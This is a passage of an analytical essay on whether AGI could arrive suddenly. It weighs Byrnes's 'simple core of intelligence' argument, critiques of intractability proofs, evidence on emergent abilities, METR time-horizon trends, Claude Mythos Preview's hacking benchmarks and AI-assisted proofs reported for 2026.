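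Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the first step. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate, including strings whose labels come from a secret code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and a photograph isn't a random pattern of dots. A method could learn from people and fail on the strings, in which case there is no contradiction.

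Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no program can learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though programs have done this since 2012. It would equally prove that no program can learn the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain the hard cases, because people can carry out any procedure, including a secret code. But people usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures, and the written steps would make learning easier. Predicting coded messages without the key is hard, but Guerzhoy replies that failing at it would hardly show that a machine lacks human-like intelligence.

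The objection succeeds because van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything that is learnable in principle, and human behaviour may be one of the easier cases. Children learn it within years, starting from brains that evolution has prepared for the task. A learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, can make an otherwise impossible search manageable. Nobody has proved whether developers can find a good enough bias for AGI.

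Even a valid proof would have covered only systems that learn to behave like people. An AI could be better than humans at science and engineering while doing things no human would do, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of a strange intelligence.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then either the standard assumption that some problems are intractable is wrong, or humans are the result of an almost impossibly unlikely event. Guerzhoy thinks it is clearly more sensible to doubt the assumption. This argument is less persuasive than the objection to the proof, because evolution didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour, so learning that way could be intractable even if evolution's task wasn't. And people would find themselves on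 a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was.

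## Whether intelligence has a simple core that could be found all at once

Anyone who expects an AI to arrive nearly fully formed must assume something like E6, the premise that general intelligence has a simple core. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for that premise.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes works on the safety of possible AI systems that would learn as the human brain does. He reasons roughly as follows:

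1. People found companies and travel to the Moon without help from a cleverer species, so some learning algorithm can do these things.
2. That algorithm is mainly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The cortex starts out with random connections and consists of about 100 million similar units, so it is more or less one learning method repeated many times.
3. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.
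4. This one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no direct connection to life on the African savannah.
5. So there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has found yet.

Byrnes thinks large language models lack this core. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention.

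Byrnes also argues that the new method would improve very quickly once it began to work. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A learner that doesn't imitate people has to start from scratch, like AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Most of the research would be over before such a learner did anything impressive, and whatever took it to the human level would soon take it further. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superhuman in nearly every field would take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two calendar years. This wouldn't require the AI to improve itself.

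Byrnes also guesses that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or at most about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten modern data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in about 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it, and he expects they would have little reason to release early versions.

### How uniform the cortex is

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Experiments on ferrets later supported this idea. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to the orientation of lines, and the animals could use the rerouted signals to see, though less sharply than usual. In people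 blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. The function of a piece of cortex therefore depends heavily on its input.

But areas of the cortex aren't identical. The main visual area in primates has far more neurons under each square millimetre than most other areas, and the motor cortex has no distinct fourth layer. Chemical gradients begin to mark out these areas before any signals arrive from the senses. The large-scale wiring is also much the same in everyone, although the connections may be close to random at the level of single synapses.

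Even a perfectly uniform cortex wouldn't explain human intelligence by itself, because mice have a six-layered cortex too. If mice use the same learning method, human abilities must also depend on size, large-scale wiring or other parts of the brain. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia asked why the missing ingredient should be in the cortex. The basal ganglia are a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions. Language models have no equivalent of them, so AGI might be a language model with some extra parts.

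The mouse also counts against the claim that the new method will have no useful early versions. A robot that could match a mouse at learning its way around an unfamiliar building would be worth a lot of money. Byrnes accepts that an early version might be profitable in robotics, but he doesn't think it would make people expect AGI.

### What the size of the genome proves

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The cortex has something like 100 trillion synapses, and even one bit for each would take about 16,000 times as much information as the genome holds. Genes therefore can't specify every connection in the brain, so they have to supply rules for growing a brain and for learning, and experience has to determine much of the wiring.

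This is a sound argument that the design is compact compared with the finished brain, but not that it is simple. If only a tenth of the genome matters and a third of that concerns the brain, that leaves about 26 megabytes, the equivalent of 500,000 lines of computer code. Nobody knows how much of it describes a method of learning and how much describes cell chemistry or inborn drives.

Experience supplies far more raw information than genes do. An eye sends the brain very roughly ten million bits a second, so in about ten minutes it sends as many bits as the genome contains. But most of this is repetitive, and the number of bits is a poor measure of importance. Spelke's experiments suggest that infants start with some knowledge of objects, places and people, and a small inherited bias could determine what a child learns from what it sees.

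Finding even a short design can take an extremely long search, as it did for evolution. Byrnes's argument requires the method to be compact, and also easy to finish once researchers have the main idea.

### From the main idea to a working machine

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the last step. The commenter points out that the main ideas behind modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to get from those ideas to today's systems. A brain-like method would probably work badly and be expensive at first. Someone with an enormous data centre could then use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a single gaming computer. Developers could also make an early version useful sooner by combining it with language models or by giving it far more imitation training than any child gets.

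The commenter also thinks AlphaZero is a worse example for Byrnes than it looks. Tenfold more computing power seems to have improved AlphaZero's play by two to four standard deviations of skill among human Go players. Going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the world champion, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the top of the human range, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

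Byrnes replies that a slow rise needs a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superhuman even after hundreds of person-years. He can't think of one. The commenter proposes efficiency as the bottleneck, because the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and closing that gap could take years.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a reason to expect that a new method could advance faster than language models did. Much of the history of language models was spent building up computing power, which now exists. A laboratory that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. But the leading companies have little reason to gamble on a new method while language models still improve with scale.

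### Deutsch's all-or-nothing ability

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks the decisive ability is either present or absent, but he doesn't conclude that AGI is near. In his theory, people are "universal explainers", who can in principle explain anything that can be explained, while other animals and existing programs can't create explanations at all. The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) traces this view of knowledge to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at theories and use evidence only to test them.

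Deutsch compares this ability with other jumps to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but a small change in the rules, letting a digit's position affect its value, makes ten digits enough for every whole number. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that a single idea might be all that separates us from AGI, since the relevant difference between humans and chimpanzees must lie in relatively few genes. He also wrote that it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had.

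Nobody can yet explain how people create explanations, so Deutsch infers that nobody can program a machine to do it. According to *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, he considers AGI inevitable but very hard, sees no sign that it is imminent, and denies that progress in AI is progress towards it. He thus accepts the ignorance argument's first premise, but he still expects the crucial ability to appear all at once.

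The weak point is the step from "nobody can explain it" to "nobody can build it", since evolution built it without an explanation.

Universality is also a poor guide to usefulness. Limited systems can be useful before a universal one replaces them, as Roman numerals were for centuries. A computer from 1950 with enough extra memory could in principle run any modern program, but far too slowly to be practical. An AI could likewise become a universal explainer and still be less useful than an ordinary language model for years.

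Differences between people are a harder test for the theory of universality. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host noted that 21% to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where some can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether people at that level could explain quantum computing. A defender of universality has to say that they could, with enough time, knowledge and interest. That claim is difficult to disprove, but it means that universal minds can still differ enormously in practice.

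Deutsch would accept that a future model had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put this test to him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* listed a candidate theory of quantum gravity among AI's recent results, but added that people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. This wouldn't satisfy Deutsch, because he puts most weight on the choice of problem.

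### A core or a large stock of tools

Byrnes mentions in a footnote that progress might depend on 10,000 separate things instead of one, which would undermine his estimate. Robin Hanson took a similar view in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. He argued that minds are powerful mainly because they contain a lot of good content, such as knowledge, skills and specialised tools, and that new overall designs matter less. If so, many people and companies will each add a little, and no small group will suddenly get far ahead. In a public dialogue with Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker raised a related objection, calling intelligence a "gadget" that solves some problems in some environments and perhaps not others.

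The two views imply very different rates of progress. Suppose human-level ability requires 1,000 equally valuable tools. A team that builds ten of them in a year has 1% of what it needs. But if a single learning method can produce 900 of the tools, the team that finds it has 90%.

Most of what an adult knows seems to be accumulated content, as the explorers who starved among well-fed local people show. But something has to acquire that content. Byrnes points out that people learning to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot get much better within hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Hanson can answer that they bring decades of experience. Both can be right if a fairly simple method needs a huge amount of content before it is very useful. Byrnes partly accepts this, but he expects a machine to acquire the content in a couple of weeks. Even at 100 times human speed, though,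 20 years of growing up would take more than ten weeks.

The history of AI methods fits neither view neatly. MIT FutureTech, a research group, tested changes to how developers train language models. Its *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the changes had small effects and together accounted for less than 10% of the total gain in efficiency. A few innovations produced most of the gain, which is evidence against a pure "many small tools" theory. But their benefits grew with computing power, so the gains came gradually.

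AI Impacts calls the case for a jump the "one algorithm" argument. A simple technology may take only one or two steps to discover, and if it is also very valuable, each step should be a huge advance. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare, so proponents would need to show why intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions. The argument also assumes that nobody has found the algorithm yet. If today's neural networks already use it, further progress would come mostly from more hardware and adjustment, and would normally be steady.

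Byrnes concedes that people rarely make a sudden, very profitable breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea, but neither changed much. The chain reaction did, but it depended on earlier advances in nuclear physics. Byrnes answers that AI may also depend on a missing piece of theory. That is possible, but the discovery would then be more like the last stage of a long research programme than an overlooked trick.

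### Language models since 2025

Byrnes wrote that language models would not become superhuman across the board, "not soon, not ever", whatever training methods or tools developers added. One of his reasons was that imitation cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. That reason is considerably weaker now that AI has helped to solve problems whose solutions no one had written down for a model to imitate. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, to be solved. By late November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems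 in mathematics.

Mathematics suits these systems, though, because a program can check the answers. Byrnes's test is a long real-world project, such as building a billion-dollar company, which no AI is known to have done unaided. He now compares language models to chess engines, which get stronger every year but will never take over the world. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that imitating people doesn't give a model the human ability to keep learning for years. That claim is more specific, but AI proofs of new theorems couldn't refute it.

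If language models count as weaker versions of AGI, then AGI can no longer arrive fully formed, because hundreds of millions of people already use them. Byrnes's scenario remains possible only if a system must use the same method as AGI to count as an earlier version of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that someone would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. The hypothesis, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, and a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof. Byrnes suggested that the proof might nevertheless be elegant in hindsight, and that a simple core of intelligence might be just as hard to find.

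On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks, including one with a second, independently written program, found no errors. The main events were these:

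| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Claude fails to prove the hypothesis but raises the share of zeros known to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% |
| 6 October | OpenAI announces a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement |
| 20 November | Alpöge announces the full proof |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues shorten it to 76,000 lines |

The proof supports Byrnes's modest point that a valuable result can stay out of reach for a very long time and then arrive quickly. It also shows how badly people can misjudge how far away a result is. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* describes a failed attempt by Claude. After that attempt, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. The proof came about three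 months later.

It is less clear whether the proof is simple. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code contained much that was unnecessary, so its original length doesn't show how simple the proof is. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the argument as one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea that is easy to state. The proof constructs mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and these two properties conflict. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 can only be zero.

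The hard estimate, however, relies on much advanced mathematics that nobody had in 1859. Two attempts to write the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves one essential bound unproved. So far, the proof looks like a fairly compact idea that depends on many existing tools, which fits Hanson's view about as well as it fits Byrnes's.

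The proof also had weaker predecessors, some of them valuable in themselves. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times, had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved. A theorem remains unproved until the last gap closes, so the final step is always abrupt, whereas a learning algorithm can work badly for years and still be useful.

Byrnes also expected language models to be only helpful tools, like a search engine, in discovering a new kind of AI. Alpöge steered Claude towards a setting that resembled an easier, already solved problem, but Claude then supplied much of what he needed to finish. If the missing core is like the Riemann hypothesis, a language model might help to find it in the same way. Byrnes says this would hardly change his view, since the danger begins after the discovery. But if a language model did help, the first people to use the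 new method would probably be at a large company that already had powerful AI, rather than a few researchers in a basement.

The analogy can't show that intelligence has a simple core. Some famous problems turn out to have short solutions, but Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after more than 350 years of attempts, still has no known short proof.

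## How suddenly abilities have appeared in AI systems

AI models' development is easier to measure than a species' or a child's, because developers can give every version the same test and know how much computing power went into each one. So E5, the premise that machines will meet a threshold like the one in human evolution, is easier to check than most of the existence argument.

### Emergent abilities

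Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart of scores against computing power, the scores stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply. They collected dozens of examples. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as history and law, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

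Developers were bad at foreseeing these jumps. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training was the cause. But PaLM, a later Google model with the same general design and about three times as many weights, beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues point out that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A smaller model trained on better data may also have the ability.

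### All-or-nothing scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no partial credit. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model's top choice to be the right option.

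Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Chance of complete success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability arrived between 90% and 99%. A short test makes the effect stronger. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it will probably look completely incapable.

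Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also deliberately made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks, which had no known jumps in ability, by scoring them strictly.

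Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answers rose even while the models' scores stayed flat. They still thought that scoring didn't fully explain the sharp rises, because these also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. But multiple-choice answers are also scored all-or-nothing. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% scores zero, and moving two points from the wrong answer to the right one can give it full marks.

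The scoring argument shows only that a steep rise in a strict score can happen without a sudden change inside the model. It doesn't show that nothing sudden happened, though it is sometimes taken to mean that. A program with one fatal error doesn't run and a proof with one false step fails, so for work like this the strict score measures what people care about. Its steep rise is a threshold effect of the kind E4 describes.

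The underlying change may also be large, even if it is smooth. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy means making a tenth as many mistakes. If mistakes halved with every tenfold increase in computing power, this improvement would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Some sharp rises in performance remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, the average error in predicting the next word, instead of by their size. On MMLU and a similar set of tests in Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The same pattern appeared under two smooth measures, the probability that the model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a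 model's probabilities and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make another model's jumps disappear.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models, including the length of the words they produced and the vocabulary they used, changed abruptly at the same point. These measures had no pass mark, so a strict pass mark can't explain the abrupt change.

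When a test mixes easy and hard questions, the total score can also show a threshold even though progress on each group is smoother, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The paper recommends checking any claimed jump with other scoring methods, on subsets of the questions and with differently worded prompts, and then looking for a mechanism inside the model.

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the way abilities are scored explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in a model's errors on single examples and in its internal workings during a single training run. They still have no general way to tell which changes in behaviour come from a change in mechanism.

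Researchers have been better at explaining new abilities than at predicting them. A threshold in loss is useful for forecasting only after some model has crossed it, because nobody can know in advance where the threshold for a new ability will be. New abilities surprised even the people who designed the models, according to *Emergence* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

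Loss also fails to measure much of the improvement in AI capabilities. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of the progress between the two models came from later stages of training, especially those that taught models to reason at length before answering.

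### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

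*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the first five of these values, and the last comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus).

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
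| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that AI systems' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's summary of METR's November 2026 update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months and reports that the exponential trend continues on the new, longer tasks.

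Did Claude Opus 4.6 jump? Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the size of the discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense is

log₂(12 ÷ 5) × 7 − 2.5 = about 6 months.

With a doubling time of four months, it is less than three. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would put the model two and a half months behind the seven-month trend and the high end almost two years ahead, so one point on this chart can't establish a jump.

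The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would seem to jump between 2 and 30 minutes.

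The overall trend is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress has been less impressive where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, inside the company, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, which is rapid but not sudden. The rate ranged from 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

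The required reliability matters just as much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that at 80% success, AI handles real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks suggested tasks more than 30 times as long.

### Epoch AI's index and the speed-up at Anthropic

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam notes that among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success.

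Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes its unreleased models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company studying it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that the index began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The figures in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) imply a recent slope of about 29 points a year. If five points still meant a doubling, the horizon would now double about every two months.

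The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the slope. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of the report. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

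The shape of the trend line is also open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models don't fit this reading. When dprkay refit the data, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit quite well. The choice between these readings depends on a few data points. Outsiders see only the models that a company releases, much like a psychologist who tests a child only every few months.

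AI Impacts says that feedback loops can make progress extremely fast without any discontinuity, which could happen if AI is speeding up its own development. Each step is only slightly quicker than the last, though the result may look much like a jump from outside. AI Impacts adds that such loops are common and very rarely run far enough to dominate, so a doubling of pace over one year doesn't show how long the loop in AI development will last.

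### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the clearest recent candidate for a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it first shared the model with selected organisations to let them secure their software.

Hacking requires finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure skill at exploiting flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

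It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at finding software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools.

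Those older tools also show that Mythos Preview's abilities did not appear all at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI found that an early version of the model was very close to GPT-5.5.

Seven months is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. The practical effect could still be large. Epoch AI thinks that if everyone had such a model, companies would have to fix security flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's size and the time that had passed, but thinks the model crossed a threshold at which its hacking skills became "quite scary".

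### The mathematical results of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several famous mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, and thezvi's *AI #196* describes further proofs arriving in quick succession, some from Google. Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen almost no such results for decades and then many in a few months.

Weaker results had come first. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. AI had also produced useful partial results on the Riemann hypothesis before the full proof.

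A steady rise in skill could have produced the flood, because a proof either works or fails and a computer can check which. A system can therefore make many attempts and keep only the one that works. Suppose a system makes 1,000 independent attempts at the 50-step task from before.

| Accuracy per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 85% | 0.03% | 26% |
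| 90% | 0.5% | 99% |

A ten-point rise in accuracy takes the system from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Longer proofs need higher accuracy, so each problem has its own threshold. If many open problems are about equally hard for AI, a system whose accuracy rises steadily will solve them at about the same time, much as a toddler's vocabulary can grow suddenly while the child learns at a steady rate.

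This calculation overestimates the model's chances because it treats attempts as independent. If a proof needs an idea that the model can't come up with, all thousand attempts will fail. Some of the autumn's proofs may have depended on a new ability to find such ideas, which would be a jump in the more interesting sense.

The threshold explanation seems more likely to be right, except that the underlying trend was not steady. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed a year before the proofs. Faster progress, more computing power and thresholds that lay close together would be enough to explain the cluster. Showing that ability also jumped would require a smooth measure of the same models on the same kind of mathematics, such as how often they find the right next step in an unfinished proof.

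### What forecasters expected

Several well-informed forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. Early in the year, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of December. About a month later, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

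Others overestimated progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. The comparison is a little unfair, since the scenario used METR's kind of task and the AI Futures Project expected real work to be harder. Because of this difference, progress in the same year could look surprisingly fast on benchmarks but surprisingly slow in real work.

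These forecasts covered general measures, not which theorems AI systems would prove or when. Forecasters who extrapolated a trend predicted its direction correctly but misjudged its rate. We would expect neither shortcoming if AGI had appeared without warning.

Christiano expects progress to be fairly smooth but very fast. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 he said there was a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

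### Systems of a different kind

All of these trends come from one family of systems, neural networks that learn mostly from human text. A brain-like learner of the sort Byrnes imagines would have no earlier points on METR's chart. Its predecessors might score close to zero on every task, and the chart would then show no sign that such a learner was coming.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the main source of OpenAI's progress shifted from predicting text to training models to reason, and METR's horizon kept growing roughly exponentially. This is some evidence that a change of method within AI doesn't necessarily cause a sudden jump in ability. But a reasoning model is still a language model with extra training, so the change was small compared with the one Byrnes has in mind.

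Games offer a longer record. AI Impacts found a discontinuity in computer chess in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go and shocked many people. But the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that researchers can plot how the methods had been improving in the background. It says the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was likewise only modestly better than its rivals on researchers' charts, but led to systems that were useful in ways earlier ones had not been.

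Benchmarks can also miss abilities that appear suddenly. METR needs tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because otherwise it can't tell one model from another. Test designers therefore tend to measure abilities that models already have in a weak form, which are the least likely to appear suddenly.

The more capable existing AI is, the smaller a future jump could be. AI Impacts compares a new AI to a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at once but on each of them replaces a player that is only slightly worse. A human-level learner would cause a smaller jump in what machines can do now, when language models already write software and prove theorems, than it would have in 2015, when it would have replaced almost nothing. Existing AI would reduce the jump less if the new system quickly went far beyond human level, as Byrnes expects.

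## Whether ignorance counts for or against expecting a sudden arrival

AI has progressed quickly without a large discontinuity in general ability, but we can't infer from that record how a very different kind of system would arrive. On that question, defenders of the ignorance argument say that nobody understands intelligence well enough to justify the claim that an AI will arrive fully formed.

### The sceptics' own versions

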